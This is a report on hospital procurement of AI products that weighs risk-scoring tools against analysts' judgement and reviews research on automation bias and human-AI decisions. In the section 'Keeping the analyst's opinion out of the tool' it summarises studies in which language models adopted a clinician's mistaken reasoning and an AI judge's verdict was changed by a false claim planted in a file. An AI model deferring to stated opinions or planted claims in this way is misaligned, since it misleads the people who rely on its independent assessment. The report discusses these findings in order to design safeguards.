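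Allowing overrides only towards caution makes it harder to miss a high-risk product. If the tool and the analyst each miss 10% of high-risk products, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. But if each also wrongly raises the tier of 10% of safe products, about 19% of safe products will get a review they don't need. The analyst also can't lower a score that is too high, for example because someone counted a function that the hospital has switched off. The hospital should let her correct the wrong answer and rerun the tool.

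An override within limits lets the reviewer correct errors in both directions, but her reasons have to be written down and checked. It also restricts her most when her judgement is furthest from the tool's score, which is when one of the two is probably seriously wrong. For the scribe, the gap is 38 points, and the rule reduces it to 15, which gives the product a moderate rating. Escalating any case where the gap exceeds the limit would be safer.

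A discussion can include facts that no questionnaire covers, such as that the only person who could maintain the product is about to leave. But it takes several people's time, and a different panel, or the same panel on a different day, might reach another answer.

### How an average hides a serious risk

An example in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) shows how far an average can dilute one bad rating. The framework rates AI agents as 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high) on each of 12 dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility and data sensitivity. The example is a typical decision support system, which gives advice and leaves the final decision to a person.

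Eight dimensions score 1. The scope of the system's decisions, the number of people a failure could affect, and the risk from combining data each score 2. Data sensitivity scores 3, because some of these systems, including clinical ones, use regulated data. The total is 17 across 12 dimensions, a mean of 1.42. ARC places the system in the high tier because any single 3 is enough, even though the mean is under the 1.5 boundary for the low tier.

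With 12 dimensions, raising one rating from 1 to 3 adds only 0.17 to the mean. A product with one serious problem (eleven 1s and one 3) has the same mean, 1.17, as a product with two modest ones (ten 1s and two 2s). The more dimensions there are, the less a single serious problem raises the mean.

Liu and colleagues keep the average to separate low from medium risk, but under their published rules it never changes the tier. A product is low risk only if every dimension scores 1, so its average must also be 1. Any 3 makes it high risk; otherwise, any 2 makes it medium risk. The worst rating therefore sets the tier, although a separate measure of autonomy can raise it. Approvers should know that an average such as "1.42" on an ARC report had no effect on the result.

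The rule is also strict. Of the seven types of agent that Liu and colleagues give as examples, four are high risk, three are medium and none is low. Patient records are regulated data, so most clinical products would score 3 on data sensitivity, which alone would put them in the high tier. A hospital could redefine the top rating, for example by reserving it for products that send identifiable records outside the hospital's control.

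Mistakes also matter more, because the rule depends on the worst of 12 ratings. If a reviewer had an independent 5% chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each dimension, about 46% of products that deserved no 3s would be placed in the high tier (1 − 0.95 to the power of 12). Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret the dimensions differently. A second person should therefore check any single rating that is enough to put a product in the high tier.

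Liu and colleagues also consider the objection that ARC is too restrictive, citing the NHS's use of AI scribes, which went ahead despite high-risk features. They reply that low risks elsewhere should not offset one high risk, and that an early warning gives developers time to build safeguards. This is a good argument for examining such a product closely, but not for rejecting it. The examples are illustrations, not assessments of real systems, and ARC was designed for agents that organisations build themselves. Liu and colleagues plan to cover procurement later.

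### Why FAIR-AI has no total

Advocate Health's procedure, FAIR-AI, does not use a composite score because, according to Wells and colleagues, hospitals rarely have the data to calculate one reliably. They also argue that weighted totals can dilute an important risk or miss the effect of how staff use the product, for example whether a person must review its output before anyone acts on it.

The tier comes instead from the ten screening questions and, if a product fails any of them, a set of in-depth questions. One high-risk answer in the in-depth set makes the product high risk, and for many of these questions "uncertain" counts as a high-risk answer. For example, if the supplier of a sepsis tool can't show that the tool works in all key patient groups, it is high risk regardless of its overall accuracy.

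Some concerns from the screen remain high whatever safeguards the hospital adds, including possible damage to trust between patients and staff, and use in sensitive settings such as end-of-life care. The published tables are inconsistent about sensitive data, which includes recordings of people. Using such data leads to an in-depth review in the screening table but makes the product high risk in the in-depth table. This difference would decide the tier of an AI scribe that records consultations, so a hospital that copies the questions has to settle it first.

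The data science team, the leader who requested the product and any extra experts judge the possible harm by describing the worst case. They agree on whether the harm would be minor and, if not, whether the way staff use the product would control it. FAIR-AI sends high-risk products to a committee.

The three objections differ in strength. The lack of data is a reason to distrust a score that looks as precise as 53, but a rough total could still help to sort a queue. The dilution argument is sound, as the ARC example shows. The objection about staff checks applies mainly to crude totals, because a questionnaire can ask about those checks, as Canada's does.

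FAIR-AI is also more mechanical than its rejection of a composite suggests. People answer the questions, and discussion between experts affects their answers, but a fixed rule then determines the tier from those answers.

### The case for letting a formula decide

Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgement since the 1920s, and the results favour the formulas. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes an early comparison of predictions about 3,000 prisoners paroled in Illinois. The formula just counted how many of 21 factors were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the formula at predicting who would succeed, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

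Paul Meehl's 1954 book reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with a formula's, and the formula matched or beat the experts in every one. By 1996, Grove and Meehl had counted 136 such studies, covering medical diagnosis, parole, job performance, bankruptcy and other outcomes. They treated a difference in accuracy as decisive if it was at least roughly as large as 50% versus 60% correct. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were about equal and 8 favoured the experts.

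In most of the studies the experts had more information than the formula, and their experience made little difference. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, so they don't show that experts should make any particular kind of decision without a formula. Formulas were also cheaper. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a US veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

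*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) analysed the same collection of studies in more detail, so its result is not independent confirmation. It found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, described statistical methods as "somewhat" more accurate.

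A hospital may not need to work out the right weights for its risk score. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that the weights often matter little. At the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings of psychology students had a correlation of 0.19 with teachers' later ratings. An equally weighted sum of test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48. The committee's figure came from only 23 students, but equal weights also beat the average judge in the four other comparisons Dawes summarised.

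His explanation is that experts are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They rated individual features and then the overall severity of each patient's disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a formula using the doctors' ratings of the features did.

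The same division of labour can settle a public purchasing dispute. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Both sides argued about particular bullets. As Dawes recounts, two researchers asked the policymakers what mattered to them, and the answers were stopping an attacker, serious injury and harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three equally. The winning bullet rated better on all three than the one in use, and the city council accepted it. The evidence that the method worked is the experts' ratings and the agreement, and doesn't include a later count of injuries.

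Grove and Meehl argue that using both methods, a common response to this research, doesn't settle what to do when the methods disagree. If a formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the committee predicts that he will do badly, the school can't both admit and reject him. A hospital has more choices, since it can run a pilot or buy with conditions, but someone still has to decide whether to act on the tool's 34 or the analyst's 72. On this evidence, a hospital that always follows the analyst needs a reason.

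### Whether those findings apply to buying AI

The findings apply most directly to supplier risk, where the outcome is clear. In a study that Dawes discusses, 43 bank loan officers examined 60 companies and judged which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time on average. Predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were right 80% of the time, and only nine officers did better. This result weighs against overriding a poor financial score because the supplier's managers seem impressive. It is less useful for a start-up funded by investors, whose accounts may be little guide to whether it will secure its next round of funding.

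Risk in use is harder to predict. The studies compared formulas and experts against a known outcome, such as a bankruptcy or a diagnosis. Hospitals rarely have a similar record of which AI products caused harm, and they never learn what would have happened with the products they rejected. If a high score leads a hospital to add safeguards, those safeguards may prevent harm and make the score look wrong.

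Hospitals also buy too few AI products to calculate good weights. Dawes says fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases for each factor to do better than equal ones. A tool with 12 dimensions would need 180 to 240 purchases with known outcomes. A hospital that buys ten AI products a year would take at least 18 years to collect them, and the products would have changed many times by then. Hospitals could collect enough cases sooner by pooling their records.

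These problems weaken expert judgement as well. An analyst who has seen few products fail can't have learned much from failures, and her experience goes out of date as quickly as a formula. Grove and Meehl make this point about staff who distrust formulas from other clinics. Dawes argues for simple formulas where nobody can measure the outcome, provided people know which factors matter and in which direction. That is often true of AI purchases. Few people would dispute that, other things being equal, a product tested on similar patients is safer than an untested one.

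A more serious difference is that much of this research measured how well people and formulas rank cases. Ranking is enough to choose the best ten applicants, but a hospital must also decide whether the best available product is safe enough to buy. A formula can rank products well and still have its cutoffs in the wrong place. The two formulas for AI agents, for example, gave similar rankings but often different labels.

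A tool can also have high average accuracy and still make the errors that matter most. If 2 products in 100 would cause serious harm, a tool that rated everything safe would be right 98% of the time. A hospital should therefore ask how well a tool identifies harmful products, not just how often it is right. There is no reason to assume that people do better at this, since the psychiatrists in the parole study were weakest at predicting failures, the equivalent of dangerous products.

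The equal-weight formulas also let strengths make up for weaknesses. That suits university admissions, where high grades can compensate for a poor test, but a secure server does not make up for an AI tool that misses cases of sepsis. FAIR-AI combines its questions by a fixed rule, which is consistent with the research on formulas even though the rule uses the worst answer instead of the average. The studies support deciding in advance how to combine ratings, but they don't show that a hospital should use an average or trust a supplier's untested cutoff.

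Dawes notes that even equal weights require the factors to be on a common scale first. If the panel's marks for supplier finances run from 1 to 10 and its marks for safety run only from 6 to 8, finances will largely determine the order of the totals, although both have the same official weight.

### Separate ratings first, overall view last

Structured judgement falls between a formula and an open discussion. People rate each aspect of the purchase separately and form an overall view only at the end. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, by Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, adapts the method from job interviews into a version called the Mediating Assessments Protocol.

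It is meant to counter people's tendency to see a case as more coherent than it is, to form a first impression quickly and revise it slowly, and to give vivid facts too much weight. For example, a panel that starts with an impressive demonstration of an AI scribe may judge weak accuracy figures more leniently.

A hospital would first list a few aspects to assess, such as the clinical evidence, how similar the test patients are to its own, data handling, the supplier's finances and the work for staff. Different people would rate each aspect from its own documents, without seeing the other ratings. Lovallo and his colleagues tell raters to judge how strongly the evidence on an aspect supports or weighs against going ahead, regardless of how important that aspect is. The panel then reviews the ratings one by one, and nobody gives an opinion on the whole purchase until all the ratings are on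 display.

The panel should first settle the aspects where a failure would rule out the purchase. If the scribe can't accurately transcribe what a third of the hospital's patients say, there is little point in discussing its price. A disqualifying fact, such as accounting fraud at the supplier, can end the process at any stage.

For repeated decisions, the protocol also recommends comparing each case with earlier ones instead of using words like "strong". A panel could ask whether a new product's clinical evidence is as good as the evidence for the best five products it has bought. Panel members may agree on that more easily than on what counts as 7 out of 10.

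The best evidence for delaying the overall judgement comes from the Israeli Army, where Kahneman redesigned the interviews for recruits in 1956. Interviewers rated six traits separately, and the simple average of those ratings predicted performance better than interviewers' overall impressions had under the old system. An intuitive rating made after the other six was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions. This supports giving human judgement some weight alongside a formula, if the judgement comes after the separate ratings. However, the army could check its predictions against recruits' later performance, and a hospital usually can't do the same for its purchases.

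Lovallo and his co-authors advise against fixed weights, partly because executives reject them and partly because criteria can interact. For example, an AI scribe with mediocre accuracy may be acceptable where doctors have time to correct its notes but dangerous where they don't. Dawes would leave less to the final discussion because he found that people combine information badly. Grove and Meehl also found that formulas allowing for interactions did only about two percentage points better than simpler ones, once they set aside one unusually large study. A panel that departs from the simple total because of an interaction should therefore name the interaction and give its evidence.

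Evidence on the protocol in organisations is thin. A venture capital firm that adopted it told Lovallo and his co-authors that it saved time and improved several investments, but the researchers say its measurable effects will take years to assess. *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, a later account whose authors include Kahneman and Sibony, also recommends it for hospitals and government agencies but does not test it there.

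A hospital could use the tool's score to set the minimum scrutiny and a critical-dimension rule to send serious findings for closer review. A panel would then rate each aspect separately before forming its overall view. Changing the tier could require a written reason, and lowering it could also require a second person's agreement. Under these rules, the score of 18 for untested accents would put the scribe in the high tier, but the panel could still recommend a pilot with patients who have those accents.

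None of the research compared these arrangements on purchases of AI, so a hospital has to choose by reasoning about which mistakes would be most serious. It can start to test its choice by recording the tool's score, the analyst's rating and the final tier for every purchase, along with any harm or failure in the following two years. With ten purchases a year it won't be able to calculate weights, but it may notice that someone had lowered the tiers of most of the products that caused trouble.

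## Keeping the analyst's judgement independent of the score

Comparing the tool's scores with the analyst's ratings is useful only if she reaches her ratings without relying on the scores. Suppose an AI scribe scores 34 and the analyst then rates it 38. She may have read the file and found little wrong with the product. Or she may have started from 34 and moved up slightly, which psychologists call anchoring. The decision record looks the same either way, but in the second case the hospital doesn't have the independent second opinion it thinks it has.

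### Following a wrong score and rejecting a right one

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias can cause. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, while in an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. An analyst makes a commission error if she sends a scribe to the committee because it scored 74, without noticing that the tool counted a referral function the hospital has switched off. She makes an omission error if the scribe scores 34 and she therefore never asks how it copes with regional accents. Omission errors are harder to find later because the file does not show which questions she failed to ask.

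An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct score, which researchers call algorithm aversion. She might dismiss a high score because the tool was wrong about another product last month, or because she has used the scribe and likes it. According to research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues, people rely less on a tool after seeing it repeat a mistake, and giving them some control over it can counter this. Time pressure and complex tasks may make people rely on it too much.

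Much of the research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, such as finding a fault in a cockpit, where there is a right answer to discover. Studies of algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust algorithms, mostly concern forecasts. A product's risk score is closer to a forecast because the hospital has not installed the product yet, so the hospital should not assume that its analysts will defer too much to the score.

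Some distrust of a score is reasonable. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people who work in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, or study those who do. One legal expert complained that a defence attorney can cross-examine an expert witness but not a risk score. An analyst can make the same complaint about a score calculated with a supplier's secret formula, but she has less reason to if the score comes from a public questionnaire, because she can look up every answer.

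How often an analyst agrees with the tool does not show which error she is making. Suppose the tool puts 10 of 100 products in the wrong tier and the analyst overrides 10 of its tiers. If she overrides the 10 that are wrong and corrects them, all 100 products end up in the right tier. If she picks 10 at random, on average she corrects one and spoils nine, which leaves 18 products in the wrong tier, compared with 10 if she had followed the tool every time.

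### A judge who saw a risk score in half of his cases

Researchers can test whether a score improves decisions by randomising who sees it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decides whether to release an arrested person on a signed promise to return or to demand a cash deposit. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation.

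The interim data covered 1,891 cases, and the judge saw the recommendation in a random half of them. His decisions matched it in about 70% of the cases where he had not seen it and about 75% of those where he had. His error rate did not change significantly.

The errors are hard to count because nobody can observe how a person who had to pay cash would have behaved if they had signed a promise instead. The researchers solved this with randomisation. The invented figures below, for 1,000 cases in each group, show how.

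| Decision and what followed | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a promise, then offended | 150 | 140 |
| Released on a promise, did not offend | 600 | 590 |
| Had to pay cash | 250 | 270 |

Let N be the number of people in each group who would not offend if released on a promise. Nobody knows N, but it should be about the same in both groups because they were formed at random. The judge demanded cash unnecessarily from N − 600 people when he didn't have the score and from N − 590 when he did, so the score led to ten more unnecessary demands. It also led to ten fewer offences by people he released, so the total number of errors was the same, although the judge made different decisions. N cancels out, so the researchers don't need to know it.

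In the real trial, following the formula alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did, so agreeing with it more often was not in itself an improvement. Even if the judge had seen the recommendation only in the kinds of case where it helped most, his error rate for new crimes would have fallen by only about one percentage point. The interim data covered around 40% of the trial's cases, and Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?* that an earlier analysis of the trial evaluated only one judge.

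Hospitals have the same gap in what they know about the products they reject. A regional buying organisation could withhold the risk score from a random half of its files and make the same calculation, but it would need hundreds of purchases. The method also works only if the score affects the outcome solely through the decision to buy, which would not be true if, for example, staff installed high-scoring products with extra care.

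### Child-protection staff who saw wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied what happens when the score is wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that rates each report from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home scored 18 or more, staff could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that a technical fault had produced some wrong scores, so the researchers could compare the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen.

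Staff noticed many of the mistakes. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool flagged as needing approval to close, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. This shows that even experienced staff can find it hard to dismiss a false alarm when they need approval to close the report. The 57% is not an error rate, though, because a report can deserve a visit for reasons the tool does not measure.

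De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the staff's success. They could open the original records, which still held the correct information, and they had time to look. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. A hospital analyst who has only worked with a scoring tool may lack this last advantage. The study looked back at past decisions, so it cannot show which of these reasons mattered.

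Grimon and Mills later ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in another child-protection agency, with 4,681 participants. Teams of about five people met each weekday to decide which families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20, and they did so in at least 73% of those decisions. Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall.

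The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the tool saved them from searching through a family's history and drew their attention to what had recently changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the tool would have done alone, but the trial had no group of families whose cases were decided by the tool. The trial confirms the earlier finding that staff can use a score without obeying it, and adds evidence that children benefited. It does not show why a score helped these teams and not the Wisconsin judge, but the reason could be that the teams had more information than their tool, or that they discussed each case.

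### How people and AI perform together

These trials are unusual in measuring real decisions. Many more experiments have compared people, AI and the two combined on set tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely results vary. But they did worse than the better of people or AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, and this loss was slightly larger for decisions than for tasks overall.

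In one experiment in their collection, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are better at telling when to trust the AI. If so, an analyst should be good at correcting a score for local accents, which she hears every day, but bad at correcting one for the chance that a supplier goes bankrupt.

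*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023, which left open the possibility that newer AI had solved the problem. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same team's update of the 2024 analysis, makes this less likely. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on experiments with generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people or AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents also chose and read the studies, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage.

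A hospital rarely knows whether its tool or its analyst is more accurate, so it can't use these averages to decide which to follow. They are still a reason not to assume that the two together will do better than either alone. The update also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with having the tool check a supplier's accounts and the analyst judge how the product would fit the wards.

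### Recommendations and plain information in emergency care

A tool can show an analyst its conclusion or only the information behind it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in an online experiment with 35 doctors and other clinicians from six American health systems. Participants had about two minutes per case to decide whether an injured child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each worked through three cases without help, three with a display that summarised the patient's condition, and six with the summary followed by recommendations. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

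The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no help (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). The summary alone had no clear effect. But the direct comparison between the two displays was inconclusive, so the experiment does not show that adding recommendations works better than showing the summary alone.

Most participants had answered before the recommendation appeared, and they seldom changed their minds. In 31 decisions, a participant with the right answer then saw a wrong recommendation, and only two switched to it. In 66 decisions, a participant with the wrong answer then saw a correct recommendation, and 15 switched to it. Answering early seems to have made people less likely to follow advice, whether it was right or wrong. The study did not randomise the order, so the people who answered early may simply have been the most confident.

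Twelve participants ignored the recommendations. Several worried about the consequences of openly disagreeing with one, such as losing their team's trust or facing legal action. A junior surgeon said they might be afraid to go against the AI. Doctors interviewed beforehand also worried about lawsuits, especially if the patient's record stored the recommendation.

An analyst's disagreement with a risk score stays on file, where a lawyer could find it if the product later harms someone. This gives her a reason to agree with the score, as does the extra work of an override. Mastrianni and colleagues recommend clear policies on who is liable. A hospital can also make the two choices more equal by asking for a written reason whether she agrees or disagrees. None of these studies tested that rule, and it takes time to follow.

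### Keeping the analyst's opinion out of the tool

If the scoring tool is a language model, the analyst's judgement can also influence the score. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 published medical cases to eight models in 21 configurations. Each model diagnosed each case alone, then again after reading a clinician's reasoning. The researchers instructed the models to do their own analysis.

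When the reasoning came from an expert, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of this gain may be copying, because the expert's list contained the answer. When the reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was significant in 14 of the 21 configurations and reached 29.8 points for GPT-4o. The exchanges were simulations, and newer models may be harder to mislead, but the drop was close to zero in only a few of the configurations tested.

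If an analyst tells such a tool that a supplier "looks solid" and then receives a low risk score, she has learned little, because the tool may have returned her own opinion in more confident prose. The problem remains even if the model can examine the documents. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a false claim about an earlier screening could change the verdict of an AI judge that was able to inspect the evidence. A note in the file such as "passed initial review" could have the same effect.

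Telling the model to ignore all human input is a poor remedy, because *Grounded but Not Immune* also found that suppressing such cues can remove helpful corrections. Lopez and colleagues had more success with three models when they signalled that the clinician was uncertain, which recovered the accuracy lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input.

The analyst should have the tool score the product, and save the result, before she gives it any of her views. If she then finds a mistake, she can give the tool the relevant fact ("the hospital has switched off referral suggestions") without her conclusion ("this is low risk") and run it again. The experiments support the separate first run. Giving the tool facts without conclusions is sensible, but neither study tested it.

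### The nearest experiments to a purchasing panel

No published experiment appears to have tested how a procurement panel reacts to risk scores. The closest evidence on AI advice comes from a competition for new ideas in global health. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, had 228 evaluators screen 48 entries. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and others saw one with written reasons. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the written reasons made evaluators more likely to follow advice to reject entries, including ones that an independent expert panel would have kept.

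The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, which seems to conflict with this. Both can be true if a good explanation persuades people to accept the AI's advice whether or not it is right, since explanations would then help on tasks where the AI is usually right.

*Will Procurement Officials be Biased to Disregard Procurement Rules* (Dekel and Dotan, 2018) cites earlier experimental research in which real bid evaluators who could see the prices favoured the cheaper bid when they judged quality. The bias disappeared when evaluators learned the prices only after they had finished marking quality. Like a price, a risk score is a single number that can influence a judgement that should be made separately.

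Results from courts and clinics show that people neither follow scores blindly nor use them perfectly. There is no reason to think analysts are different, though the effects are probably not the same size. Hotline staff handle thousands of reports and can learn where their tool goes wrong, while an analyst may see ten products a year. Hotline staff can also use the county's own records to check a wrong score, but much of an analyst's evidence comes from the supplier. But an analyst has weeks to decide rather than two minutes, if her other work allows it.

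### Rating the product before seeing the score

The analyst should read the file, rate the product and lock her rating before anyone shows her the score. She can then enter a revised rating beside the original, so the hospital can see how often the score changes her mind and in which direction. If she fills in the tool's questionnaire herself, she will be able to guess the score, so either someone else should fill it in or she should rate the product before she does.

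There is evidence that this step helps keep the analyst's judgement independent. Studies reviewed by Mastrianni and colleagues found that people accept fewer recommendations when they must first decide for themselves or wait for the advice. But they accept fewer correct recommendations as well as wrong ones, so the step may replace automation bias with stubbornness. This is another reason to escalate large disagreements rather than wait for her to back down.

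### Keeping panel members apart until they have rated

Members of the NHS chest-scan panels already marked bids separately before they met. None of the experiments here tested this step, but there is a statistical argument for it. Suppose five members each rate a product with a typical error of 10 points. If their errors are independent, the typical error of their average is about 4.5 points. If they all hear the same confident colleague first and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has a typical error of about 7.7 points, which is not much better than one person's rating.

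The members should still meet afterwards. The child-protection teams discussed every case, and Grimon and Mills think this may have contributed to their results. The chair can collect the ratings in advance and display them all at once, so that nobody adjusts a rating to match the most senior member's.

### Showing the evidence before the number

Even after the analyst has locked her rating, she should see the tool's rating on each dimension, and the document it is based on, before she sees the total. She is less likely to be reassured by a total of 34 if she has already seen 18 out of 20 for untested accents.

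The pricing experiments support withholding a number until people have marked everything else. The Allegheny study is consistent with a benefit from giving staff the original records, though it did not isolate the records' effect. No study tested showing the dimensions before the total, so the case for that order rests on common sense. If the tool also writes a justification, the findings of Lane and colleagues are a reason for analysts to read it only after checking the documents.

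### Arguing against the score

Before the panel settles on a tier, one member should write the strongest case that the score is wrong. For the scribe, which scored 34, the case would rest on the untested accents. For a product that scored 74, it might be that most of the points come from functions the hospital will not use. The member should do this even when everyone agrees with the score, because the panel and the tool may both have relied on the same false claim by the supplier.

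Asking for a counter-argument is a common-sense step, but Mastrianni and colleagues did not test whether it improves decisions. Some of the emergency clinicians did say that a recommendation they disagreed with made them stop and think. Panel members should take turns at the task, or the panel may start to discount the person who always objects.

### Allowing enough time

Some experimental evidence supports giving analysts more time. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two experiments. In one, people saw an AI prediction at the start, and with more time they moved further away from wrong predictions. In the other, people saw an AI recommendation after making their own decision, and with more time they were more willing to give up their own answer and accept the AI's. More time seems to make people less attached to whichever answer came first, whether it was the AI's or their own. However,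 the participants were not experts, and their tasks took far less time than reviewing a purchase.

A hospital can measure how long its reviews take. If an analyst needs six hours to read a file properly and receives four files a week, she needs 24 hours a week for reading alone. If she has only 12, the hospital should give her two files and either delay the other two or find a second analyst to read them. If it asks her to read all four in half the time, she will probably rely on the score.

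## Writing the recommendation and its reasons

An analyst who has had time to read the file must still explain her conclusion to people who haven't read it. The approver needs enough detail to disagree with her. Later readers may include a losing bidder, an auditor or a colleague deciding whether to renew the contract, and by then the analyst may have left.

UK law leaves the contents of the record largely to the buyer. Under section 98 of the Procurement Act, a public body must keep whatever records it considers sufficient to explain each material decision in awarding a contract, as well as its communications with suppliers before signing. It must keep them for three years after it enters into the contract. A hospital with a five-year contract could therefore delete its reasons two years before the contract ends, unless another rule required otherwise. The hospital would be wiser to keep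 the record for as long as the product is in use.

### What the decision record should contain

The list below is more specific than the Act. Each item is there because someone is likely to need it later.

| Item | What to write | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The functions the hospital will switch on, and the patients and staff they affect | Staff may later use the product for something nobody assessed |
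| Options compared | Rival products, a solution without AI, and buying nothing | A product can seem good when nobody has looked at the alternatives |
| Evidence relied on | Each document's date, page and product version | Another person can check it |
| Score | The number, the tier, the tool's version and every answer entered | Another person can rerun the tool |
| Analyst's own ratings | Each rating, when she locked it, and any later change | Readers can see whether she rated the product before she saw the score |
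| Override | The old tier, the new tier, the reason and who agreed | Readers can tell a correction from a way round the rules |
| Dissent | Who disagreed, and about what | The approver learns which points the panel did not settle |
| Conditions | What must happen, by when, and who will check | A condition that nobody checks has no effect |
| What would change the recommendation | A result or event, and a review date | Nobody can quietly lower the standard later |
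| Signatures | Name, role, date and what the person is signing for | An analyst's signature on the evidence is different from an approver's on the purchase |

Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) propose a similar list in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*. They want public buyers to require AI systems to log their inputs, outputs, reasons and model versions, and to show which actions a person took. Otherwise, they warn, a system's outputs can determine decisions while people become "passive verifiers". They have not tested the proposal in practice. It concerns the AI that a public body buys, but a hospital could ask the same of a scoring tool.

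The entry on what would change the recommendation is easy to leave out because the analyst has to commit herself before she knows the result. Before a pilot of an AI scribe, she might write that she will recommend buying it if its error rate is at most two percentage points higher for patients with strong regional accents than for other patients. If the pilot finds a gap of six points, the sponsor can still argue for buying the scribe, but he can't claim that a gap of that size had always been considered acceptable.

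### Reasons that only repeat the score

Suppose the analyst writes, "The scribe scored 34, which is low risk, so we recommend buying it." This reason is weak because it depends entirely on the tool's score, and the sentence gives no other support for the purchase if that score is wrong.

A sound recommendation might read, "We recommend a three-month pilot before any purchase, because the supplier has no results for speakers with strong regional accents, who make up a third of our patients." A reader can check both facts by asking the supplier for results and looking at who attends the clinics. A reader who accepts them can still argue that a pilot is the wrong response.

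An easy test is to delete the score and the tier from the sentence and see whether a reason remains. The test can miss restatements that contain no number. For example, "the product presents an acceptable overall level of risk" only rewords the low tier.

Overrides also need specific reasons. "The panel raised the tier on the basis of professional judgement" doesn't give a later reader any reasoning to check. "The panel raised the tier from low to high because the tool gives accents only a fifth of the total weight, although a failure there would affect a third of our patients" explains what the panel thought the tool had got wrong. If the panel agrees with a low score for a cleaning-rota product, it could explain that a manager checks every rota before staff receive it.

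### The Evidence-to-Decision format

Panels that write clinical guidelines also have to turn a large body of evidence into a recommendation that people outside the panel can check. Many use methods from the GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) Working Group. *GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) frameworks* (Alonso-Coello, Schünemann and colleagues, 2016) describes the group's format for this step. The group designed it because decision-makers sometimes overlook important criteria, give some too much weight or fail to use the best evidence.

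A panel begins by writing down the question, including the alternative and the outcomes that matter. It then works through criteria such as the size of the benefits and harms, the certainty of the evidence, cost, acceptability and feasibility, recording a judgement, the research evidence and any additional considerations for each. Finally, it draws a conclusion and justifies it, with notes on how to carry out the decision and monitor the results.

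A panel can choose its judgements from a fixed set of answers. In *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS*, a protocol for writing dietary guidelines, a panel deciding whether a problem is a priority can choose "no", "probably no", "probably yes", "yes", "varies" or "don't know". The last two would be useful to a hospital, because a panel that must give a mark out of ten may write 5 when it doesn't know.

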